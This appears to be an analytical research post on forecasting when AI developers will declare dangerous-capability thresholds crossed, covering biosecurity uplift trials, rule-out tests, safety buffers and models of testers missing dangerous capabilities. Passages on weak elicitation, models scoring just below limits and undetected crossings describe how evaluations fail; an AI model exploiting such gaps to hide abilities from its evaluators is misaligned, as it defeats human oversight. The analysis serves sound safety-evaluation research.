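| OpenAI High, AI self-improvement | GPT-5.6, 2026 | None of the three models reached the threshold |

Most new models don't cross a new threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary High designation in biology as ChatGPT agent, so its release was not a new crossing in that area. A forecaster who assigned every launch the same chance of a new crossing would overestimate it for some models and underestimate it for others, because a crossing is more likely when the previous model was already close to the threshold.

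Negative findings also vary in strength. The finding on self-improvement is an unqualified statement that the models fell short. The finding on ASL-4 was similarly clear, because Anthropic's policy required it to rule out ASL-4 before releasing a model under ASL-3. A statement that a company lacks definitive evidence of a capability is barely a negative finding, and in OpenAI's biology cases it accompanied a High designation.

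### What outsiders expected

The AI 2025 survey closed on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI published the Deep Research card 36 days later. The card's Medium ratings were enough to resolve the cybersecurity and autonomy questions, for which respondents had given probabilities of 60% and 65% over the whole year. Some people at OpenAI had probably seen relevant test results while the survey was still open, and could have given much higher probabilities without any great insight into AI progress.

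On biology, the respondents' median forecast was too low, at 30%. Under the old framework, a model could reach High either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents who explained their forecasts had argued that a truly novel threat would be too hard, which may have been right, but the second route was enough to reach High.

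Respondents also doubted that models would give novices meaningful help. Epoch AI counts this as an error and thinks GPT-5.2 met the standard. But OpenAI says it designated two earlier models, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, without definitive evidence that they could give novices such help. Respondents may therefore have correctly judged what the models of mid-2025 could do but failed to predict how OpenAI would act when it was unsure.

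The survey's 30% can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's February warning, because the respondents answered before it. Metaculus's forecast on the same CBRN question is a better comparison. It was 40% on 8 July 2025, 20 days after OpenAI predicted that upcoming models would reach High and nine days before it released ChatGPT agent. The forecasters seem to have given far too little weight to a prediction from the company making the decision, but there were only nine of them, and some may have expected that a High in biology alone wouldn't count.

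The Forecasting Research Institute's virology panel made a similar error about long-form questions on creating biological threats. It did not expect strong AI performance on them until around 2030. By the end of February 2025, the month the panel's survey closed, OpenAI was reporting that its own test of this kind was almost saturated, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty.

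Not every outsider did badly. Ajeya Cotra wrote that her forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels had turned out fine.

### Skill, inside information or control

Developers' warnings have a better record than these outside forecasts, but that doesn't show that developers are better forecasters. They knew about unreleased models, and they made the decisions that the outsiders were trying to predict. Developers had each advantage to a different degree from one warning to the next.

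OpenAI's first biology warning is the closest to a real forecast. It came 142 days before the designation, concerned future models in general, and was based on a stated expectation that rapid improvement would continue. But OpenAI had early o3 results when it wrote the warning, and the model it later designated was closely related to o3. By June, a month before ChatGPT agent launched, the company very likely had a version of it to test. The Astra warning reported a preliminary test result. Anthropic's activation implemented a decision the company had already made, so its accuracy is weak evidence about forecasting.

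A company's control over the decision has limits, because declaring a threshold crossed just to make its warnings come true would mean accepting delays and interruptions like those over Astra each time. It seems more likely that the test results led to both the warnings and the declarations, and that the company's attitude to caution decided the borderline cases.

Separating forecasting skill from access and authority would take a different kind of record. A developer could write down dated probabilities before it starts training a model and publish them after release. It would still control the declaration, so it should also forecast the scores on which the declaration will depend, preferably scores that an outside evaluator will measure. Staff at one company could also forecast another company's declarations. If they did no better than well-informed outsiders, their success in forecasting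 their own company's declarations would probably come from access and authority. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from the next threshold, which is a reason to expect modest results from either test.

### What a warning is worth to an outsider

Outsiders can't see a developer's results, but they can use its warnings as evidence. Let *D* be a declaration within the period and *W* a public warning. Bayes' rule gives

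P(D | W) = P(D) × P(W | D) / [P(D) × P(W | D) + (1 − P(D)) × P(W | not D)]

Suppose a forecaster starts with the survey's 30% probability of a declaration. She thinks the company would issue a warning in 80% of the cases where a declaration follows and in 20% of the cases where none does. After a warning, her probability should rise to 63%. If she instead puts those rates at 90% and 60%, perhaps because the company likes to appear careful, her probability should rise only to 39%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a warning is much weaker evidence when false alarms are common.

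The record contains few clear false alarms. OpenAI's biology warnings, Anthropic's statement about near-future models and OpenAI's announcement about Astra were each followed by a separate event within five months. Three successes are weak evidence, though, because there would be a 5% chance of three in a row even if only 37% of such warnings came true. The sample is also biased, because people may forget warnings that aren't followed by a declaration.

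The forecaster also has to predict what the company will do in doubtful cases. The tests might show that a model has crossed the threshold, show that it clearly hasn't, or be inconclusive. Suppose she gives these outcomes probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, and assumes that the company always declares in the first case and never in the second. The probability of a declaration is then 10% plus half the probability that the company declares when the tests are inconclusive.

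| How often the company declares when the evidence is unclear | Probability of a declaration |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% |
| Half the time | 35% |
| Always | 60% |

Her opinion of the model is the same in every row. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 was close to the last row, because it required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. The survey's 30% could reflect low expectations of the models or a belief that OpenAI would wait for proof. Survey designers could find out which by asking separately about the test results and the company's response.

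A developer's wording gives a rough indication of how soon it will act. OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp" 142 days before it acted. Its prediction that "upcoming" models would reach High came 29 days before, and its statement that it couldn't rule out Critical came 25 days before. These are single examples from one company, and the last concerned a different hazard. Still, "cannot rule out" deserves much more weight than the other two phrases, because it refers to a particular model that the company has already tested.

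### Forecasting Critical capability in biology

The most consequential open question about threshold declarations is when OpenAI will declare a model Critical in biology. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), provides recent evidence. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would produce dangerous new ideas from short, open-ended prompts. They concluded that it was weak at this and struggled to combine known biology into creative or novel threats.

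The finding resembles one from July 2025, when specialists from the company Signature Science found that ChatGPT agent could summarise published work on novel threats but gave no significant help in designing feasible ones. Two similar findings 16 months apart suggest that progress on this ability has been slow, or at least hard to detect. However, the GPT-6.2 exercise simulated an adversary without specialised knowledge, while OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns help to an expert, who might get much more out of the same model.

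A model can also meet OpenAI's definition a second way, by completing the full production cycle by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Sequitur Research tested a related ability by having GPT-6.2 Astra plan and run a simulated project on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes without further guidance. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a strong result might not apply to an ordinary one.

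Two other new tests, which OpenAI describes as exploratory, are further from the threshold but may give earlier notice. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses only 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a model could score well or badly by luck. EUREKA-Bench requires a model to produce new methods in computational biology, and grades their novelty separately from how well they work.

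Outsiders could in principle track these scores from one model to the next, as they do with hacking tests, but they would not know what score should worry them. OpenAI has yet to set an indicative threshold for the laboratory simulation. If it publishes one, that alone would be a reason to raise the probability of a declaration, since companies tend to define a limit more carefully when they expect to need it.

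## Why risk thresholds are hard to anticipate

If OpenAI publishes an indicative threshold for its laboratory simulation, outsiders can forecast when a model will reach it. They still won't know whether OpenAI will then declare the model Critical in biology, because a capability threshold describes what a model could do, or help people do, in the real world. A test score is only indirect evidence of that.

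### From a test score to harm

A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation suggests that a model has knowledge or skills an attacker could use, and those skills may give people uplift. Most forecasters predict only the scores, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's CB-1 are about uplift. The companies care about uplift because it may make a catastrophe more likely.

A rough formula describes the step from uplift to harm:

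R ≈ N × p

*R* is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, *N* is the number of serious attempts that year and *p* is the chance that any one of them succeeds. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the yearly risk is 0.1%. If a model doubles each attempt's chance of success, the risk rises to 0.2%. If the number of attempts also doubles because the work now looks easier, it rises to 0.4%. An uplift trial can measure only the change in *p*, not *N*, and only for the steps that participants attempt.

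Experts can estimate these later steps, but their estimates vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by staff at Amazon and Nemesys Insights. More than 500 people with little technical training wrote plans for CBRN attacks, some using a pre-release AI model and others only the internet. Technical experts and specialists in terrorism and organised crime then rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. For biological plans written with the model, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the other specialists put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are projections, because nobody can test a plan by carrying it out.

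*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers. The review is mostly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and the actual risk.

### How much uplift is "meaningful"?

In 2024, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 now refers to a model that can "significantly help". OpenAI's High threshold requires "meaningful" assistance. None of these terms is defined numerically. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies and found that all of them scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk they would accept. The study also found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

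The choice of number would make a large difference. Gupta and colleagues count an improvement as material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the measurement scale, which is ten points on a scale from 0% to 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues' example of a worrying effect was a fivefold improvement. Here is how two invented results would fare if both rules applied to success rates:

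| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | At least ten points higher? | At least five times higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 20% | Yes, 13.4 points | No, 3 times |
| 1% | 6% | No, 5 points | Yes, 6 times |

A forecaster could predict both success rates perfectly and still not know whether a company would call the uplift meaningful.

Past decisions give little help in inferring a numerical threshold. In Anthropic's 2025 trials of written plans, as Gupta and colleagues tabulate them, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic activated its stronger protections for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4. A dividing line of about two would fit those two decisions but is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. One Anthropic document gives a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company considered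 safely below the threshold. The 2025 trials had only eight to ten people in each condition, too few to distinguish such ratios reliably, and Anthropic also considered other evidence.

### When a model passes the rule-out tests

A rule-out test is most useful while harmless models still fail it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with that ability would score low on the test only 5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the developer's new probability after seeing the score:

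| How often harmless models score low | Probability of danger after a low score | Probability of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 70% |
| 50% | 2% | 32% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |

In the bottom row, the test has become saturated. Nearly every model passes it, dangerous or not, so a pass barely changes the original 20%.

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in assessing its models' biological risk. The models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence but considered the results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

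Under a precautionary policy, these uncertain cases lead to a declaration. Anthropic's earlier rule reserved lighter safeguards for models "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. In the table's bottom row, a developer following that rule would probably add safeguards even though it thought the model was 79% likely to be harmless. An outsider predicting the date of a precautionary designation may therefore do better to forecast when a model will pass the last convincing rule-out test than when a model will become dangerous.

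A low score can also mislead. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can't establish an upper bound on a model's ability, because better elicitation may later reveal more. If weak elicitation made a dangerous model score low 30% of the time instead of 5%, a low score in the table's top row would leave an 8% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of about 1%. Barnett and Thiergart consider the problem less serious for human misuse than for AI systems acting on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers could, but an autonomous system might use abilities that no human has elicited.

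In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating the work of entry-level researchers. But it wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold. A forecaster who had predicted that Anthropic would not declare the threshold crossed would have been right, though the company was already taking some of the precautions that a declaration would have required.

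### Thresholds that change before the answer arrives

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since the first policy of September 2023. Six of them changed a capability threshold or how Anthropic interprets one, which averages to about one such revision every six months. Someone forecasting an Anthropic declaration a year ahead should therefore expect some definitions to change by then, though perhaps not the one they are forecasting.

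Anthropic substantially reworded its threshold for the most serious biological and chemical weapons within a year. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective that February, referred instead to significant help for threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and specified weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

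The current CB-2 wording, from May 2026, is easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. A catastrophe comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, and significant help to a competent team may not qualify. To update an earlier probability, a forecaster would have had to judge which condition was more likely to prevent a declaration, which depends on details of biology and of Anthropic's testing that outsiders mostly can't see.

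The February rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions required a specific level of safeguards for each threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe instead of giving fixed lists of future controls. Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguous evidence, a political climate opposed to regulation, and requirements at higher levels that one company would struggle to meet alone. The last two don't concern how capable its models were, so forecasting a threshold several years ahead partly means forecasting politics and competition.

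Thresholds may need revising even when they include a number. Version 3.0 set its threshold for automated AI research at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the overall rate. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

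### How the decision rule changes the answer

Even if the definition stays fixed, a developer has to combine the results of several tests. Suppose it runs five, and a new model has a 20% chance of failing each one, meaning that it shows enough hazardous ability to cause concern. If the results are independent, the chance that the model fails at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%

and the chance that it fails all five is

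0.2⁵ = 0.03%

Given the same model and the same forecasts for each test, a company that declares a threshold crossed after any failure would do so about two times in three. A company that requires five failures would do so about once in 3,000 times.

Real test results are unlikely to be independent. A generally more capable model tends to do better on every test, and weak elicitation can lower all the scores. Hazard tests may be less closely related than the ordinary benchmarks Ruan and colleagues studied, but some correlation is very likely.

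The next table uses a simple model of correlation. A correlation of 0.25, for instance, means that the five tests all give the same result a quarter of the time and are independent the rest of the time. The chance of failing any single test is still 20%.

| Correlation between tests | Model fails at least one | Model fails at least three | Model fails all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
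| 0.25 | 55% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 13% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation makes the strict and lenient rules more alike, and with perfect correlation the choice of rule doesn't matter. Even a small correlation greatly raises the chance of five failures, by more than 150-fold between the first two rows. The exact figures depend on how the correlation arises. If the chance of failure instead varies smoothly from model to model (a beta-binomial distribution), a correlation of 0.5 gives 39% for at least one failure and 6% for all five. A forecaster who multiplies separate probabilities will badly underestimate the chance of a declaration under a rule that requires every test to agree, and overestimate it under a rule that requires only one.

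Gupta and colleagues provide a real example. They assessed their model in four domains using four criteria:

| Criterion | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift compared with the internet alone | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction in at least 10% of the sample | Yes, 69% | Yes, 19% | Yes, 68% | Yes, 26% |
| Technical instruction behind more than 70% of plans | Yes, 97.8% | Yes, 96% | Yes, 96% | Yes, 97% |
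| Estimated success above historical rates | On one of two measures | No | Yes | No |

The framework requires a model to meet all four criteria, and this model met them all only in the radiological domain. If any one criterion had been enough, it would have crossed the threshold in all four domains. The developer then added safeguards against the radiological risk and retested the model, which no longer met the criteria. Anyone forecasting such a result would also have to specify whether they meant the first test or the retest.

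An improvement on any one of many expert ratings can satisfy the material uplift criterion, which creates a risk of false alarms. If a model that is no more helpful than the internet is compared with it on 20 independent ratings, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one rating will look significant 64% of the time. Gupta and colleagues guard against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. They also require the improvement to appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. These precautions make a positive result more convincing, but they make it easier to miss a real effect.

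### Estimates of the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people to go directly from an AI result to the probability of harm. Both surveys asked about 2028, but they differed in several other ways:

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 to February 2025 | August 2025 or later |
| People behind the median | 46 experts in biology and biosecurity | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts |
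| Event | A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | A human-caused outbreak that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Baseline risk | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Imagined result | AI matches the best of five virologist teams on a written test | In a repeat of the laboratory trial, 25% of novices with models succeed, compared with 5% without |
| Risk given that result | 1.5% | 0.7% |

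Different people answered the two surveys at different times, so we can't safely conclude that a good score on a written test worries people more than a fivefold improvement in laboratory success, even though that seems to be the pattern. But the mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the results. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the first survey's superforecasters answered similarly to its experts. The second survey's broader definition of the event should also have produced a higher baseline, but the baseline was the same.

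In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, slightly lower than the 1.5% for the written test. If the test matters only because it predicts practical help for novices, the influenza figure should be higher. Some experts may have thought that a model as good as top virologists would also help skilled people, or the difference may just be noise.

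The first survey's figures also imply a view about how likely the test result was. The overall risk is the average of the risk with the result and the risk without it, weighted by the chance of each. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given the result at 1.5% can't consistently give the result more than a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5), or the risk without it would have to be negative. This fits the panel's belief that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, although a median needn't reflect any one person's views.

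OpenAI's o3 then matched the best team in April 2025. If the first panel's answers had been a reliable guide, the estimated risk should have risen towards 1.5%. The second survey took place after the institute published the o3 result, but its baseline was still 0.3%. The new respondents may have disagreed with the earlier panel or not known about o3. People may also find a test result alarming while it seems remote, and less important once a model has achieved it and nothing terrible has happened. A company that based a threshold on the first survey would have had good reason to act in 2025, but much less reason if it had used the second.

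In the second survey, a fivefold improvement in the trial raised the estimated risk by a factor of only 2.3, perhaps because novices account for only part of the danger. If a third of the baseline risk came from people like the trial's participants and their contribution grew fivefold, the total would rise by a factor of 2.3. The rest could come from skilled attackers and laboratory accidents, which the Forecasting Research Institute counted as human-caused. Respondents may also have doubted that success in the trial would carry over fully to making a dangerous virus. When they imagined half of the participants succeeding, their median estimate of the risk rose to 1.3%.

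The trial found no significant benefit from AI. After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is weak evidence of a real change in opinion, since a footnote in the institute's account suggests that the original median was either 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on which respondents it includes. Opinions in the original survey also varied far more than the median moved. A quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

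These estimates will be almost impossible to check. A yearly risk of 0.3% means one such epidemic every 333 years on average, and a risk of 1.5% means one every 67 years. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, that will be consistent with both estimates. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about benchmarks and trials, but they get practically no feedback on the last step, from uplift to harm.

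### Did models give novices uplift in 2025?

Two assessments of 2025 seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's CBRN risk level to have risen to High and thought GPT-5.2 could meaningfully help novices, but the Active Site laboratory trial that summer found no significant benefit from AI.

The two assessments concern different models, and GPT-5.2 came out after the trial. A newer model might have given better advice, though nobody has shown that it would have changed the laboratory results.

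OpenAI's current definition of High also compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while the trial compared models with the internet of 2025. If ordinary search engines and online videos had become more helpful in those four years, the trial would understate uplift as OpenAI defines it. The effect may be small, since the internet in 2021 already had plenty of instructional videos, but using the 2021 baseline could only increase the measured uplift.

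Finally, help might count as "meaningful" even if no one finishes the task. One reader could reasonably call the model group's partial progress meaningful, while another might require a higher rate of complete success.

OpenAI's declaration is good evidence of how the company responds to uncertainty, and it justifies answering "yes" to a question about the company's risk level. But because the declaration was precautionary, it is poor evidence that novices could do more. Epoch AI's judgement that GPT-5.2 fits a definition doesn't measure how many people would succeed.

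The trial is the most direct evidence about practical work, and it makes a large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely. But it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and is a poor guide to later models or more skilled users. Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study supports the narrower claim that models helped novices answer hard biology questions. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biological plans, but they tested a single unnamed model and relied on expert ratings. Together, these studies suggest that models help substantially with written problems and at most moderately in the laboratory. Whether that crosses a threshold depends mainly on what the threshold's author meant.

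### The case for numbers

Numerical thresholds would remove some of this uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues want developers to set measurable criteria before collecting data, so that nobody can reinterpret an awkward result afterwards. Outsiders could then forecast the result directly and compare developers. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue for stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, because a company that later weakened its standards would have to change a visible number.

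The cut-offs still depend on judgement. Gupta and colleagues chose 10% for expert-level instruction and 70% for technical instruction after discussions with experts. If the cut-off for expert-level instruction had been 20%, the biological result of 19% would not have met it.

The historical comparisons are more questionable. For each domain, Gupta and colleagues calculated the share of past plots in which attackers used a weapon, then checked whether experts gave the model-assisted plans a better chance than that. The cut-off was 7% for radiological plots (three of 42) and 26% for biological plots (23 of 89). Experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance, well above the radiological cut-off but below the biological one. A domain in which a smaller share of past plots led to weapon use therefore gets a stricter limit. That may be sensible for detecting improvement, but it doesn't mean that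 the radiological plans were more dangerous in absolute terms.

Whether a risk estimate crosses a threshold also depends on how ratings are combined. Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two expert panels' averages, which put the biological plans' chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6%, below the 4% cut-off. Averaging the two panels would have given about 11%, above the cut-off. Publishing the rule in advance lets outsiders see these choices and calculate the result under a different rule, though it doesn't make the choices correct.

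### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend those assumptions to outside experts. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the substitute tasks can't do the real ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

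Claims about future models need further assumptions. A developer that relies on early warning signs must assume that the signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for evaluators to notice them. It must also track everything that makes models more capable, and forecast the results accurately. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that evaluators had no track record of such forecasts, and that there might not be enough generations of models before a dangerous one to establish one.

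Barnett and Thiergart propose letting regulators stop development if a company fails to justify its assumptions. They concede that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a strict version of the rule might halt much of the work on frontier models. Critics could fairly say that this decides whether to continue before any test has shown danger. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that a developer shouldn't claim a system is safe based on assumptions it can't defend.

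The disclosure requirement would be useful even without the power to stop development. If a company stated that it considers a model safe because novices can't complete a certain kind of work without expert troubleshooting, forecasters would know that a strong result on a troubleshooting test could change the company's decision. They now often have to infer this from a safety report published after the decision.

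### The case for discretion

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced predefined tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the risk threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious compared with the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

The history of rule-out tests supports this argument. If Anthropic had permanently tied a threshold to one of the biology tests its models now pass, it would have had to declare the threshold crossed on evidence it no longer considers informative. A fixed test also gives a company an incentive to train its models to score just below the limit, whether or not that makes them safer. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but warn that it leaves outsiders little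 to assess in advance.

Developers' discretion is easiest to justify in choosing tests and interpreting surprising results. It is harder to justify leaving unstated how much uplift matters, because a developer can replace an outdated test and still aim to detect, say, a doubling in novices' success. Anthropic recognises that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide whether a company's safety argument is good enough. This would give the company less control over the decision, but forecasters would then have to predict the third party's judgement.

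A better compromise would be for a developer to publish a numerical threshold before testing, but be free to depart from it if it publicly explains each departure. OpenAI's indicative thresholds partly follow this model, since a score above the threshold leads to a review instead of an automatic declaration. Forecasters could then predict separately whether a model will reach the threshold and whether the developer will follow it. After several models, the published departures would also show how often the developer overrides its threshold and whether it usually does so to be more cautious or less.

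## Deciding how early to prepare when the forecast is uncertain

Even if a developer announced which score would lead to a declaration, it would still have to decide when to start building the safeguards. Safeguards take months to build, so starting when a model crosses the threshold is too late. Starting years ahead wastes money and may produce safeguards that suit the wrong kind of model. To choose when to start, the developer needs to estimate how long the safeguards will take, how likely a model is to cross the threshold within that time, and how bad it would be to start too early or too late.

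### The preparation rule

Let *C* be the extra cost of acting early, *L* the loss that early action avoids if a model crosses the threshold, and *p* the probability of a crossing. Acting early costs *C* whatever happens, while waiting costs *pL* on average. It is therefore worth preparing when

p > C / L

Suppose a developer needs six months to build safeguards against misuse for hacking, and is deciding whether to start this month or next. Starting this month costs an extra $2 million, mostly because engineers have to leave other projects sooner. If a model crosses the threshold within the next six months, starting a month later will delay its release by about another month, which costs $20 million. The developer should therefore start this month if it thinks the chance of a crossing within six months is above 10% ($2 million divided by $20 million).

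The relevant period is the time the safeguards take to build, because the developer is choosing between starting this month and starting next month. If it is sure that no model will cross the threshold for two years, it has no reason to start today and can check the forecast again next month without losing anything.

A forecast can be good enough for this decision and still get a poor Brier score. At a ratio of 10%, a developer would start immediately whether it put the chance of a crossing at 30% or 90%. The AI 2025 survey's forecast of 30% for OpenAI's CBRN level scored badly, but if the risk was spread evenly over the year, it implies a chance of about 16% over six months, which would have been enough for the developer in the example to start preparing.

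The loss is usually the hardest part to estimate, and it depends on whose losses count. Suppose the developer would release the model on time without adequate safeguards. Its own loss might be small, while the expected harm to the public from a month without protection might be $200 million. Counting that harm lowers the ratio to 1%. A company that considers only its own revenue will therefore tend to start later than the public would want. The loss should include only what the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent half the harm, *L* is half as large and the ratio doubles.

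Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar argument about the statistics of uplift trials. They consider it worse to overlook a model that helps an attacker past a catastrophic threshold than to raise a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple comparisons, such as the Bonferroni correction that Gupta and colleagues used, can hide real risks.

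### How wide a safety buffer has to be

A safety buffer is a margin between the level of ability that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. Developers need one because models keep improving while the safeguards are under construction. If an ability doubles every *D* months, then over *m* months it grows by a factor of

2^(m/D)

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, gives a concrete danger level. A model reaches the framework's hacking tier when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The best models have probably passed that level already, since AISI later estimated a time horizon of 14 hours with a large token budget, but it still illustrates the arithmetic.

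The table assumes the safeguards take six months. The doubling times of 8 and 4.7 months are AISI's successive estimates for hacking tasks, and four months is close to its estimate for general software tasks. The last two columns show what happens if the developer plans for the eight-month trend and starts work when models reach 4.8 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Level at which work should start | Models' level when the safeguards are ready, if work starts at 4.8 hours | Delay |
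|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 hours | 8 hours | None |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 3.3 hours | 11.5 hours | 2.5 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2.8 hours | 13.5 hours | 3 months |

A buffer based on the slow trend would be too small if either of the faster trends holds. AISI revised its estimate from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, so a developer that had set its buffer using the earlier estimate would have needed to widen it.

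Infrequent testing makes the problem worse. If a model reaches the trigger level just after a test, nobody will notice until the next one. With *T* months between tests, the buffer has to cover growth of

2^((T + m)/D)

If the doubling time is 4.7 months and safeguards take six months of work, testing every six months requires a 5.9-fold buffer. Testing every three months lowers this to 3.8-fold, and testing every month to 2.8-fold. Frequent testing is therefore an alternative to a very wide buffer, and it takes fairly little time, at least when the tests are automated. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can finish automated tests within days. Tests of whether a model removes a bottleneck for attackers take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Uplift trials are too slow to repeat this often.

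These formulas assume smooth growth, but capabilities can jump suddenly with a new model. If a single new model triples the time horizon, a buffer of 2.8 times is too narrow no matter how often the developer tests. Developers can reduce this risk by increasing capabilities in small, planned steps, an approach that the Frontier Model Forum says leads to fewer surprises.

Weak elicitation can also use up a buffer. AISI's 14-hour estimate falls to about 2 hours with a small token budget. A developer that tested with that budget would have thought its models were well short of an eight-hour threshold, even though an attacker with more tokens could already have passed it. Improving the tests may therefore be more urgent than refining the growth forecast.

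### How long testers might take to notice

The buffer formulas also assume that a test detects the crossing as soon as someone runs it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which tests can miss dangers. It places all dangers on one scale and assumes that tests never give false alarms, so no test detects a danger beyond an AI model's true level. The testers' estimate of an AI model's danger is the highest level that any test detects.

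Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where testers have better tests. If the rate is a constant *k*, the probability that testers haven't yet noticed a crossing is

P(missed) = exp(−k(y − y\*))

where *y\** is the threshold and *y* is the model's true level, above the threshold. The further a model goes past the threshold, the more tests have a chance of catching it. If the rate varies, *k*(*y* − *y\**) becomes the total of the rates between the two levels.

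Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5, with danger rising by one unit per time step. They compare two scenarios, one with four times the detection rate of the other, and their reported results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5.

| Detection rate | Average delay before detection | Chance of never detecting the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | Close to 0% |
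| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

The average delay can be misleading because it counts only the crossings that testers eventually detect. It is shorter in the last row than in the second only because testers miss most of the crossings they would otherwise have detected late.

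Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay to a third. But good tests up to and just beyond the threshold aren't enough if there is little testing of more dangerous levels, because a crossing that the first few tests miss may never be detected. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested part of the scale, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% in both scenarios.

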